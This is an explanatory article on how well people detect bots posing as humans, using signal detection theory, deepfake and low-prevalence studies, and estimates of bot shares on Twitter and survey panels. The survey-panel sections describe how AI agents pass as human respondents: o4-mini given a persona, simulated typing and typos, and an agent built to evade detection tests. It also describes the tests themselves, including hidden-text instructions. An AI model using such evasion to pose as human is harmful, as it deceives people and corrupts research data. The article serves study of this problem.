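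Yan and colleagues measured a d′ of 0.117 for undisclosed AI teammates. At a bot share of 20%, the best criterion is 1.39 ÷ 0.117, or about 12 standard deviations above the midpoint. Virtually no conversation gets that far, so a judge with this d′ does best by always answering "human", which is right 80% of the time. A conversation two standard deviations above the midpoint seems more machine-like than about 98% of the others. Even so, it multiplies the odds of a bot by only 1.26, which raises the probability from 20% to 24%.

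A judge this weak should also change most of their verdicts when their estimate of the share of bots changes slightly. Under the formula, a judge who believes that 45% of participants are bots should accuse about 4% of them, and raising that belief to 55% should raise the accusations to about 96%, even though the conversations are the same.

So far both mistakes have counted as equally bad. If they aren't, the ratio of their costs enters the formula in the same way as the share:

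c* = (ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] + ln[cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]) ÷ d′

Suppose again that bots are 20% of participants and d′ is 1.29. For a moderator who considers a wrongful ban four times as bad as a missed bot, the best line is at 2.15, which catches 7% of bots and flags 0.3% of humans. Someone whose new online friend has just asked for money might consider a missed bot ten times as bad as a false suspicion. Their best line is at −0.71, which catches 91% of bots and flags 53% of humans. If missing a bot is exactly four times as bad as accusing a human, that ratio cancels the four-to-one odds that a participant is human, and the best line is at the midpoint.

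The formula gives equal weight to a fourfold difference in costs and a fourfold difference in numbers, but people may not. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when rewards and frequency drew people's attention to different targets, frequency had the stronger effect, although unequal rewards did help people find the rare targets.

### Fake videos at 50% and at 20%

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, tested what people do when fakes are rarer. Deepfakes are videos, images or recordings that someone has altered with machine learning. Participants watched silent 12-second clips of a single face, answered "real" or "fake" to each, and learned after every answer whether they were right. The researchers had removed fakes with obvious faults and fakes that looked identical to the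 original. Half of the clips were fake for one group of about 180 people, and a fifth were fake for another group of the same size.

| | Half fake | One fifth fake | Best possible at one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 73% | 55% | 33% |
| Real clips flagged | 28% | 16% | 4% |
| d′ | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| Criterion | −0.01 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| Answers that are right | 73% | 78% | 83% |
| Clips called fake | 51% | 24% | 10% |

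(The first column has the hit and false-alarm rates of the imaginary judge from the start, whose d′ was 1.2. Josephs and colleagues calculated d′ for each participant and then averaged, which gives a slightly higher figure.)

The small drop in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the criterion rose sharply. Participants who saw few fakes were about as good at telling them from real clips, but were more reluctant to say "fake". Josephs and colleagues conclude that existing studies, which mostly use equal numbers of real and fake items, underestimate how easily deepfakes fool people. They are right about the share of fakes that people miss, which rose from 27% to 45%.

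Measured by accuracy, though, the participants still called clips fake too often. They were right 78% of the time, compared with about 72% if they had kept the first group's hit and false-alarm rates, so requiring more evidence before calling a clip fake helped. But answering "real" on every clip would have scored 80%. Their criterion had moved less than half of the way to the best one.

They may have cared more about missing a fake than about doubting a real clip. Their threshold for calling a clip fake would be best for someone who considers a miss about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Alternatively, they may have tried to call clips fake about as often as clips were fake. They called 51% of clips fake when half were fake and 24% when a fifth were, though the most accurate judge would have called only 10% fake in the second case. These averages fit both explanations.

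When Josephs and colleagues kept half of the clips fake but showed each for only two seconds, or made people count digits while they watched, d′ fell to just over 1.0. Hurry and distraction made it harder to see the difference between real and fake clips. When fakes were rare, people could still see the difference but needed a larger one before they called a clip fake. Someone who skims replies on a site with few bots could have both problems.

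Rarity hardly mattered when the evidence was strong. In another version, software exaggerated the flaws in the fakes until the faces rippled and warped, and people caught 95% of them whether fakes made up half or a fifth of the clips. The formula predicts this. At the lower share, people reached a d′ of 3.85, which puts the best criterion at only 0.36, and a judge who used it would still catch 94% of fakes.

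This experiment used videos and told participants the correct answer after each of 100 similar judgements, which makes it a favourable case for adjusting to the share. People in a chat can ask questions, which viewers of a clip cannot, but they usually get weaker evidence and almost never learn whether their partner was human.

### Misses in luggage, X-rays and email

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It is best known from visual search, in which people look for an item among distractors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% in a 2005 study, misses rose from 7% to 30%. Researchers have since found the effect in simulated baggage screening, mammograms and driving hazards. Professional radiologists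 and airport security officers show it too.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials and one with targets in about half. The criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Sensitivity did not reliably differ. The criterion shifted more when the gap between the two shares was larger, so people seem to respond to how rare targets are, not just to whether they are rare or common.

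The 1.8 figure may be too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests that small studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Usable data were also available for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The direction of the effect is in much less doubt than its size.

According to one leading account of visual search, described by Caruso and colleagues, searchers set one threshold for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they look before giving up. The second threshold matters in chat too, because someone who gives up early might never ask the question that would have exposed the bot. Josephs and colleagues' clips each show a single face to judge, so they mostly test the first threshold.

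*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) studied a task closer to the problem of bots. People handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, where attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages, and attacks were more likely to succeed at 1%. *You shall not pass* studied fake IDs, which require deciding whether two photographs show the same person. When mismatched faces were rare, people missed a larger share of them and were comparatively confident in these mistakes.

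Most of what comes through an email filter, a passport desk or a forum is genuine. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to chat, users in a place with few bots will miss most of the disguised ones. That is often the right outcome if the goal is overall accuracy, but it also means that the first bots to enter a trusted community are the least likely to be caught.

### When nobody says who was right

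Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began to reduce the share of blue ones for some students. Those students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In signal detection terms, their criterion fell as the target became rarer, whereas under the formula it should rise.

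The effect persisted when people were warned that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they were told to be consistent and when they were paid for consistency. It also occurred with more complex concepts. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject ambiguous ones.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, explained why the two lines of research disagree. The low-prevalence experiments had usually told people after each trial whether they were right, and the dot experiments had not. They ran the dot task with and without feedback on the same people, lowering the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they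 didn't. Sensitivity barely changed in either case.

The proposed explanation is that people can keep track of both their answers and their mistakes. Someone who tracks only their answers may notice that they keep saying "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and start calling more dots blue. Someone who is also told about their mistakes will notice that most are false alarms, because so few blue dots are left, and will become stricter.

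The wrong-way shift seen without feedback is less reliable than the low-prevalence effect seen with feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells, a possible sign of leukaemia. The share of abnormal cells dropped from 50% to 20%, the same shares that Josephs and colleagues used. With feedback, both groups raised their criterion, though the professionals raised theirs less. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion significantly. In face-matching tasks without feedback, some studies found a shift towards more accusations and another found none.

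Lyu and colleagues suggest that concept change is strongest when a category has no clear standard, as with "blue" or "unethical". Whether an account is a bot is a matter of fact, but users can rarely check it, so they judge whether a message sounds like a bot, which has no fixed boundary. Users without feedback may therefore well behave like the people who judged dots, though the results with dots alone are not enough to be confident of this.

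Telling people how common a target is can also move their criterion in the right direction. In earlier work that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite, people judging blood cells without feedback became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when researchers told them at the start of each block that abnormal cells would be rare. In another experiment, researchers gave three groups of radiologists different figures for how common disease was, then showed them all the same chest X-rays. Radiologists who expected more disease did not detect significantly more of the actual disease, but they correctly cleared fewer healthy patients, probably because they began to see disease in healthy chests. Since everyone saw the same images, only the believed share could have made the difference.

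People also carry old habits into new settings. In the blood-cell experiment, some novices started with feedback, and by the end of that part 20% of the cells were abnormal. When the share went back to 50% and the feedback stopped, these novices kept a strict criterion of about 0.9 through all 120 trials. The professionals were strict from the beginning, even without feedback, perhaps because abnormal cells are rarer in their daily work. Someone who learned to judge strangers online in 2015 could be just as slow to notice that the share of bots has changed.

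Misleading feedback can instead make people too quick to report something rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare. News stories about people fooled by chatbots might have a similar effect, because they report missed bots, while few newspapers cover the many people mistaken for bots.

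### Accuracy as a straight line

If people don't adjust at all, predicting their accuracy is simple. Park and Levine (2001) set out the arithmetic for lie detection, where researchers had been quoting a single accuracy figure for decades. Their model treats accuracy as a weighted average:

accuracy = share of lies × fraction of lies caught + share of truths × fraction of truths believed

If the fractions of truths and lies that people judge correctly stay the same, overall accuracy changes linearly with the share of lies. People tend to believe one another, so they judge truths more accurately than lies, and their accuracy is highest where most people are honest. In 2006, Levine and colleagues tested this by varying the proportion of honest messages and found the predicted linear relationship.

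By the same arithmetic, the hit and false-alarm rates that Yan and colleagues measured for bots would give an accuracy of 70% where bots are 5% of participants, 64% where they are 20%, 52% where they are half and 36% where they are 90%. People would seem to have become much worse at recognising bots, although their d′ would be the same throughout.

Josephs and colleagues' results show where the model fails. The hit and false-alarm rates at a 50% share predict 72% accuracy at a 20% share, but participants reached 78%, because with feedback they raised their criterion and both rates changed. The Park–Levine line is a reasonable guess for people who get no feedback and haven't been told the share. When bots are rare, it underestimates the accuracy of people who know more. If concept change occurs, however, the line overestimates accuracy, since people would make more accusations when fewer were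 deserved.

### Being told to expect a bot

Warning people that a partner might be a machine raises the share of bots they expect from near zero to a level they have to consider. Kober and colleagues (2026) studied 21 women in text conversations with either an AI or a human experimenter, comparing those who had received such a warning with those who had not. Ramos reports their accuracy as 85% with a warning and 52% without one. Even if all 21 contributed to both figures, the margins of error would run from about 64% to 95% with the warning and from about 32% to 72% without it.

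If the effect is real, the warning did more than make people readier to say "bot". Suppose half of the conversations were with an AI. A judge who can't tell the two apart will be right half of the time, however readily they say "bot", so a warning that changed only that readiness would leave accuracy at 50%. To reach 85% with no bias toward either answer, a judge needs a d′ (a measure of how well they can tell the two apart) of about 2.1. Perhaps the women who knew about the AI asked better questions or watched for different things. Or perhaps the others noticed the same oddities but never considered that a machine could be the cause.

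A warning is not enough when a model is well disguised, because people also need some sign they can recognise. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, yet they usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human when it was given a persona.

Practice could do more than a warning, at least to shift the criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Wolfe and others in which people searched for rare targets, with occasional short bursts where targets were common and the searchers got feedback. The searchers became more willing to report a target, and remained so when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. A site could train its moderators the same way, using batches of known bots and giving feedback. The moderators would then catch more bots but also accuse more humans, so the training is worthwhile only where missing a bot does considerably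 more harm than accusing a human.

### When most participants are bots

The experiments above mostly compare an even split with a lower share of targets. Psychologists have studied very common targets much less, largely because the practical problems that interest them, such as detecting cancer or finding guns in luggage, involve rare targets. The claims below about places where most participants are bots are therefore extrapolated from the theory and from experiments on other tasks.

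The same theory applies in reverse when bots are common. At a bot share of 80%, a judge with a d′ of 1.29 should lower the line to −1.07, as the first table in this section shows, and will then catch 96% of bots and wrongly flag 67% of humans. A judge with a d′ of 0.117 should call everybody a bot. Where bots are this common, even an ideal judge will usually mistake a human who chats in an ordinary way for a bot, because ordinary chat isn't strong enough evidence to overcome the odds.

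People's behaviour would depend on whether they knew how common bots were. In visual search, people tend to report a target more readily when targets are common. If users knew that most accounts were bots, and adjusted as incompletely as Josephs and colleagues' participants did in the opposite direction, they would catch about 84% of bots and wrongly flag about 45% of humans as bots. They might adjust even less, because they usually lean towards answering "human".

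Users who don't know the share of bots could do much worse. When Levari and colleagues increased the share of blue dots in one of their experiments, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. If the same happens with bots, then as they become more common, slightly mechanical replies that once stood out will start to seem human. A judge with a d′ of 1.29 and a line at the midpoint is right 74% of the time when half of the participants are bots. If the share rises to 80% and the line stays at the midpoint, accuracy remains 74%, nine points below the best possible. If the line instead drifts up to 0.5 above the midpoint, accuracy falls to 62% and the judge misses 44% of the bots.

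## How many of the participants online are bots?

More than half of the requests for web pages now come from software, but most of that software never talks to anyone. No comparable figure exists for the share of bots among the strangers a person might meet online. The best measurements come from survey platforms, where companies pay people to fill in questionnaires and researchers can hide tests for bots among the questions. Their estimates range from under 1% to about 40% of respondents, depending on the company and on what the researchers counted as a bot.

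### Page requests and people

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, posted that bots were making 57.5% of requests for web content. Cloudflare delivers and protects pages for millions of websites, so it sees a large part of the world's web traffic. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that Prince had predicted three months earlier that bots would not overtake people until 2027, and that he called the classification of traffic "a bit messy".

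Cloudflare counts HTTP requests, which its documentation page *HTTP requests* defines as complete requests that reach a website Cloudflare serves. The chart of bots against humans includes only requests for HTML, the file with a page's text and layout (Affiverse, 2026). Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* charts all HTTP requests, and bots make up a minority of these. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data to put their share at 33.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5% in the third. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests its images, fonts and scripts. Many bots don't request these files, which probably explains most of the gap between the two measures.

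The date when bots overtook people is uncertain. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025) cites Cloudflare's annual review, which found that non-AI bots already made about half of all page requests in 2025, more than people did. AI bots made another 4.2%. Fortune (2026) reports that the French company Thales dates the crossover to 2023 and puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2026. It also notes that no provider can see the whole web.

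These figures measure requests, not the number of participants. In an example from Tech Times, a person shopping for a camera might open five pages, while an AI agent doing the same task can fetch thousands. Suppose 1,000 people each open 50 pages in a day. If AI agents then carried out just 34 tasks of 2,000 pages each, bots would make up about 57.5% of requests. The agents could be working for the same 1,000 people, and none of their requests would be a reply to anyone. But the summary of *Bots outnumber humans online*, a radio item by Wong and Ma (2026), states that "Bots now outnumber people online", which a listener could easily take to mean that most strangers on a forum are bots.

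### Accounts, posts and replies

On a single social network, bots' share of accounts can differ widely from their share of posts. If 5% of accounts are bots and each posts 20 times as often as a human account, bots write 51% of the posts. But if each bot post gets a tenth as many views as a human post, bots write only about 10% of the posts people see.

Bots can account for an even more disproportionate share of messages from strangers, because one program can hold hundreds of conversations at once. If 1% of the profiles on a dating site were bots, and each bot sent 100 first messages a week while each person sent two, about a third of first messages would come from bots. Someone who received a first message and relied on the share of profiles would greatly underestimate the chance that a bot sent it.

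In 2017 Onur Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. A year later the Pew Research Center used a classifier from the same research group to study tweets that linked to popular websites, and attributed 66% of those links to suspected bots. Both estimates could be right, because automated accounts share links far more often than people do.

### From flagged accounts to bots

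To estimate what share of accounts are bots, researchers usually start with a sample of accounts that people have labelled "bot" or "human". They use it to train a classifier, a program that scores how bot-like an account is. Then they run the classifier on a new sample from the platform and count the accounts that score above a chosen threshold.

That count gives the share of accounts flagged, which includes some humans and leaves out some bots. The two shares are related like this:

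flagged share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how many people have a disease from the number who test positive.

If a detector catches 90% of bots, wrongly flags 5% of humans, and flags 9% of all accounts, the true share of bots is (9 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 4.7%. The bots it catches make up about 4.2% of all accounts, so more than half of the accounts it flags are human.

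The threshold alone can change the flagged share enormously. Here is the same detector, with the same d′ of about 2.9, at three thresholds on a platform where 4.7% of accounts are bots:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 9% |
| Loose | 97% | 15% | 19% |

Correcting each row for its error rates gives the same 4.7%, but researchers can do this only if they know those rates. The false-alarm rate matters most when bots are rare. If the medium threshold flagged 9% of all accounts and 3% of humans, 6.9% of accounts would be bots. If it flagged 8% of humans instead, only 1.2% would be bots, and if it flagged 9% of humans, there might be none. Researchers usually measure the false-alarm rate on one group of people and then apply it to another, whose members may write or behave differently.

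### Twitter's disputed 5%

For years Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its daily users. Elon Musk agreed to buy the company in April 2022. In May he said the deal was on hold over this figure and suggested that the real one was at least 20%. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, replied that staff reviewed thousands of randomly chosen accounts by hand and could see private information, such as phone numbers and IP addresses, that outsiders could not.

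The numbers in the dispute measured different things. Twitter estimated the share of fake or spam accounts among users who logged in on a given day and could be shown advertisements. Its count would include a human scammer but not a harmless account that automatically posts the weather. Varol and colleagues had looked for automation among accounts that tweeted regularly, so their 9% to 15% did not contradict Twitter's 5%.

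Musk's lawyers relied partly on Botometer, a public tool from the group behind the 2017 estimate. Twitter answered that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's own account as very likely a bot. Twitter's lawyers also told the court that two firms working for Musk had estimated the share of bots at 5.3% and 11%. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial, so no court ruled on the number. As the table above shows, either side could have gotten the figure it wanted by applying a fairly good detector to the same set of accounts.

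Researchers had criticised estimates of this kind before the lawsuit. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts already known to be human or bot. It misclassified both kinds, especially outside English, and an account's score could cross the threshold over time. If the 2017 classifier had the error rates given above for the medium threshold, its estimate of 9% to 15% would fall to about 5% to 12%. The classifier was also trained on bots from the 2010s, so its hit rate might not be as high for accounts that run on language models.

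### Social platforms since ChatGPT

Recent figures for social platforms are scarce. Meta estimated in early 2025 that about 3% of Facebook's monthly active users were fake accounts. That category includes fakes run by people, and outsiders can't check the estimate. The numbers that X, Reddit and dating companies do publish tend to be counts of removed accounts. A large number of removals may mean that a site has many bots or that it is good at catching them.

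The share of posts that contain AI text is easier to measure than the share of participants who are bots. For a paper published in 2025, Zhen Sun and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on posts from three sites. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share of posts it flagged rose from 1.8% to 37% on the blogging site Medium and from 2.1% to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit.

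ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nearly everything the detector flagged in January 2022 was a false alarm. If that month's flagged share is used as the false-alarm rate, and the detector is assumed to catch every AI-written post, the corrected shares for October 2024 are about 36% for Medium, 38% for Quora and 1.2% for Reddit. The correction barely changes the figures for Medium and Quora, but on Reddit people probably wrote about half of the flagged posts. All three shares would be higher if the detector missed some AI-written posts.

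But people can also post AI-written text, so the share of bots on Medium and Quora could be far lower than these figures, and the data can't show how much lower.

### Survey panels

Survey companies pay panels of people small amounts to answer questionnaires, which gives anyone with a capable bot a reason to enrol it many times. Although a survey isn't a conversation, panels are the best-measured case of bots posing as humans, because researchers can give every respondent the same hidden tests and compare the results with those of people they have met in person.

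*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that a bot could pass as a human participant in online surveys. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built the bot on OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it an age, an income, a home state and a memory of its earlier answers. It typed one key at a time and made plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. When a question asked for superhuman knowledge, such as reciting the Constitution, it nearly always declined.

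Bots can be capable without being widely used. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint led by Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific, measured how common they were among survey respondents. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents as bots on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and 1% or fewer on the other platforms.

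Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies were flagged, compared with about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. The main detector was an automated check of the software environment in which someone took the survey, backed up by six behavioural indicators. It did not analyse the text, although the article describes the result as a search for text that a human probably hadn't written. A person who copied an answer from ChatGPT into an ordinary browser could pass the check.

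In a trial before the study, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%, but it is almost certainly lower, because the check flagged 1% or fewer of participants on nearly every platform in the main study. The share of AI agents the check catches is less certain, because the trial covered only five kinds of agent, one of which Prolific had built.

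The flagged respondents gave inconsistent answers and showed poor comprehension, while three chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey outperformed humans on nearly all measures. Gordon concluded that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. Prolific funded the study and sells access to respondents, so it had a stake in the result. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and objected that outsiders could not verify the findings because the company had not released its detector.

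### A second count, with a human baseline

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) reports much higher numbers. The researchers gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms. Some familiar tests were useless because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed them. The researchers kept five tests that few humans but many agents failed.

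The most effective test flagged participants who typed unusually fast or evenly, or who pasted text in suspicious ways. Other tests used instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see, or questions that reveal more knowledge than a person would likely have. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, while every commercial agent given simple instructions did.

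The middle column below shows the correction with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The last column assumes that 6% of real people online would fail, the rate at which the estimated share of bots on Prolific would be zero.

| Platform | Failed a test | Bots if 2.4% of humans fail | Bots if 6% of humans fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% | 0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% | 3% |
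| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% | 5% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% | 9% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 18% | 14% |
| MTurk | 41.0% | 40% | 37% |

A higher false-alarm rate is quite plausible because someone at home can look up an answer and paste it in, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas research assistants supervised the people in the room. The samples were also small. Prolific's 6% was 12 people, and it did not differ significantly from the in-person group's rate. MTurk's figure stays near 40% under either assumption, unless real people there fail the tests far more often than people elsewhere.

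The hit rate could be wrong too. An expert who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that four of the tests never detected. The expert did not try to evade the fifth, to avoid breaking the terms of web browsers. No row of the table would count agents like this. Zhang and colleagues think they are rare because this one took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. That reasoning applies to people who want the payment, but someone who wanted to influence a poll might accept the loss. The tests always detected agents that had instructions for avoiding AI tests but no access to the survey, unless a human helped them.

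In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) mistakenly treated the uncorrected failure rates as bot rates. They wrote that the study confirmed significant penetration by AI bots on all major platforms, "ranging from 6 to 41%". The 6% is Prolific's failure rate, which Zhang and colleagues called comparable to that of verified humans.

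### Why the panel numbers disagree

MTurk had the most flagged respondents in both studies, but one study flagged at most 16% there and the other 41%. The studies differ by a larger ratio on other platforms. Writing for CloudResearch, which runs two of the sources in the table, Robinson reported in *The Bots Have Arrived* that fully autonomous AI agents made up less than 0.1% of the company's traffic. The 9% estimate for its Connect platform is about a hundred times as high.

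Much of the disagreement may come from how to count people who use AI. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that the debate confuses three cases: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes one survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that is registered on a panel under its own identity. An agent of the third kind has to build a history and pass checks on its device and behaviour, which Westwood's experiments did not attempt. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sound. A typing test can catch a person who pastes from a chatbot, while Prolific's environment check probably won't.

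Such people are common. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) collects earlier estimates. In one online survey, 34% of participants reported using a language model. Researchers who combined a classifier with keystroke records estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used one when summarising text. In another study, up to 45% of participants copied or pasted something, though they may have had reasons other than using a language model. If a tenth of online respondents pasted in a way that Zhang and colleagues' tests flagged, that alone would account for the failure rates on most of the platforms.

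Careless people can also look like bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Litman's finding that poor answers on MTurk between 2018 and 2023 probably came from humans. In a preprint, Gordon reached a similar conclusion about current panels, where differences in how carefully people answered were several times as large as the effects of agents or AI help.

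Autonomous bots probably make up a few per cent of participants at most on the better panels. MTurk has many more respondents who aren't answering the questions themselves, though it is unclear how many of them are programs.

### How few bots can tip a poll

Even if only a few per cent of respondents are bots, they can change a close result. In a poll of 1,599 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 respondents, so 17 extra respondents that are bots and all name the other candidate would reverse it.

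Westwood calculated how many bots it would have taken to change the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 bots, or 0.6% to 3.1% of respondents in a poll of average size, would have changed which candidate was ahead. Between 55 and 97 would have pushed the new lead outside the margin of error. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per response.

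The calculation assumes that every bot backs the same candidate. People who run bots for the payment have no reason to make them do this, and if the bots split evenly, they would barely affect the lead. An attacker would also have to get the bots into the panel and hope that the pollster sampled them. Westwood thinks polls that contact people through random phone numbers or postal addresses are likely to be immune.

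Shares this small are hard to measure. If a test wrongly flags 2.4% of people, a pollster could not use it to tell a poll with 0.6% bots from one with none. But the pollster can still drop everyone who fails the test without knowing the share. This would remove 2.4% of the genuine respondents and most bots of the kinds that Zhang and colleagues caught. When they asked whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22.

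### Are most conversation partners now AI?

The claim that most conversation partners are AI can refer to chatbots that people choose to talk to or to bots that pose as strangers. Good usage figures exist for chatbots. Economists from OpenAI and Harvard reported that people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or 2.6 billion a day. WhatsApp announced in 2020 that it carried about 100 billion messages a day. Even with ChatGPT's replies included, that is about one ChatGPT message for every 20 on WhatsApp alone. Chatbot use has grown since, and some people surely talk to AI more than to anyone else, but these figures are far below a majority.

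There is much less evidence about hidden bots. Traffic figures don't measure them, and neither do counts of AI-written posts, since people also paste in text from chatbots. The highest share in the panel studies is 40%, on MTurk, where people answer surveys for money, and that figure may include many humans who used a chatbot. On a particular dating site or comment section, most of the accounts that approach newcomers could still be bots, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of such a place.

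Even Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 with humans invited to watch, doesn't provide a measured share of bots. The site soon advertised about 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz then found its database exposed and counted only about 17,000 human owners behind them. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program, so a person could post as one. The registrations show how many agents people signed up, but not how many were active or how many of the posts people wrote themselves.

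## When do people suspect a bot, and whom do they suspect?

People who chat with strangers rarely have a figure in mind for the share of bots, and they usually don't wonder whether the stranger is human. They start to wonder when something seems odd, such as a reply that ignores their question. As AI has become more familiar, people have begun to wonder more often, even where there are practically no bots.

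### Suspicion starts with a trigger

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain why people fall for lies, fits this pattern. It holds that people accept what others tell them, without considering whether it is true, until a trigger makes them doubt it. The trigger might be an awkward manner, an obvious motive to deceive or a warning from a third person. According to *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a strong enough trigger makes listeners suspicious, so they examine the message more closely, but they go back to believing it if they don't find enough to conclude that it is a lie.

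Psychology researchers often use confederates, assistants who pretend to be ordinary participants. The real participants almost never suspect them, so they detect this lie close to 0% of the time, according to Levine (2021) in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*. When researchers ask people to sort true statements from lies, people are right 54% of the time on average, according to Levine in *When to believe lies*. Being asked makes people suspicious, so an experiment that asks "human or bot?" can't show how often they would have wondered unasked.

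Under Bayes' rule, the share of bots affects every judgement about a stranger, whereas truth-default theory holds that it has no effect until something makes people suspicious. If the theory is right, a forum with 30% bots would feel the same to its users as one with 1%, as long as the bots did nothing odd.

A rival theory gives the share of bots a larger role. Chris Street's Adaptive Lie Detector theory, which *In their own words* applies to victims of fraud, holds that people who lack good evidence about a statement judge it by how common lies are in that situation. On this theory, people believe strangers because most communication is honest. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, call this an "educated guess". People should then be wary from the start in a place they think is full of bots.

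Street's theory predicts that someone who believes a third of accounts are bots will be more suspicious in an ordinary chat than someone who believes one in fifty are. Levine's theory predicts no difference until something odd happens. Nobody seems to have tested this with bots. The nearest evidence comes from *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, which reports three preregistered studies in which people who generally trusted others were no more likely to judge statements true. This is some evidence against the idea that people start from a running estimate of how honest others are, but Street's theory concerns particular situations, and general trust is a poor measure of what someone expects on a dating site.

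The default may also be weaker online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods. But the participants had been asked to judge information, and that task may itself have triggered suspicion.

### What people believe the share to be

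People give high estimates when researchers ask them how common bots are. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants estimated the share of social media accounts that were bots. The average answer was 31.9%. After sorting 20 Twitter profiles into bots and humans, without learning whether they were right, participants raised their average estimate to 37.8%.

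Participants may have raised their estimates because they generalised from a small batch of profiles that the researchers had stocked with bots. But the study had no control group, so answering the same question twice could also have raised the estimates. The researchers call even the first figure an overestimate because it exceeds every estimate in the dispute over Twitter, including Musk's.

Once someone suspects an account, how sure they feel depends partly on how common they think bots are. If the imaginary judge from the earlier examples made the same estimate as the average participant, they would feel 55% sure of an accusation before the sorting task and 61% sure after it, even on a site where bots were rare and most accusations were wrong.

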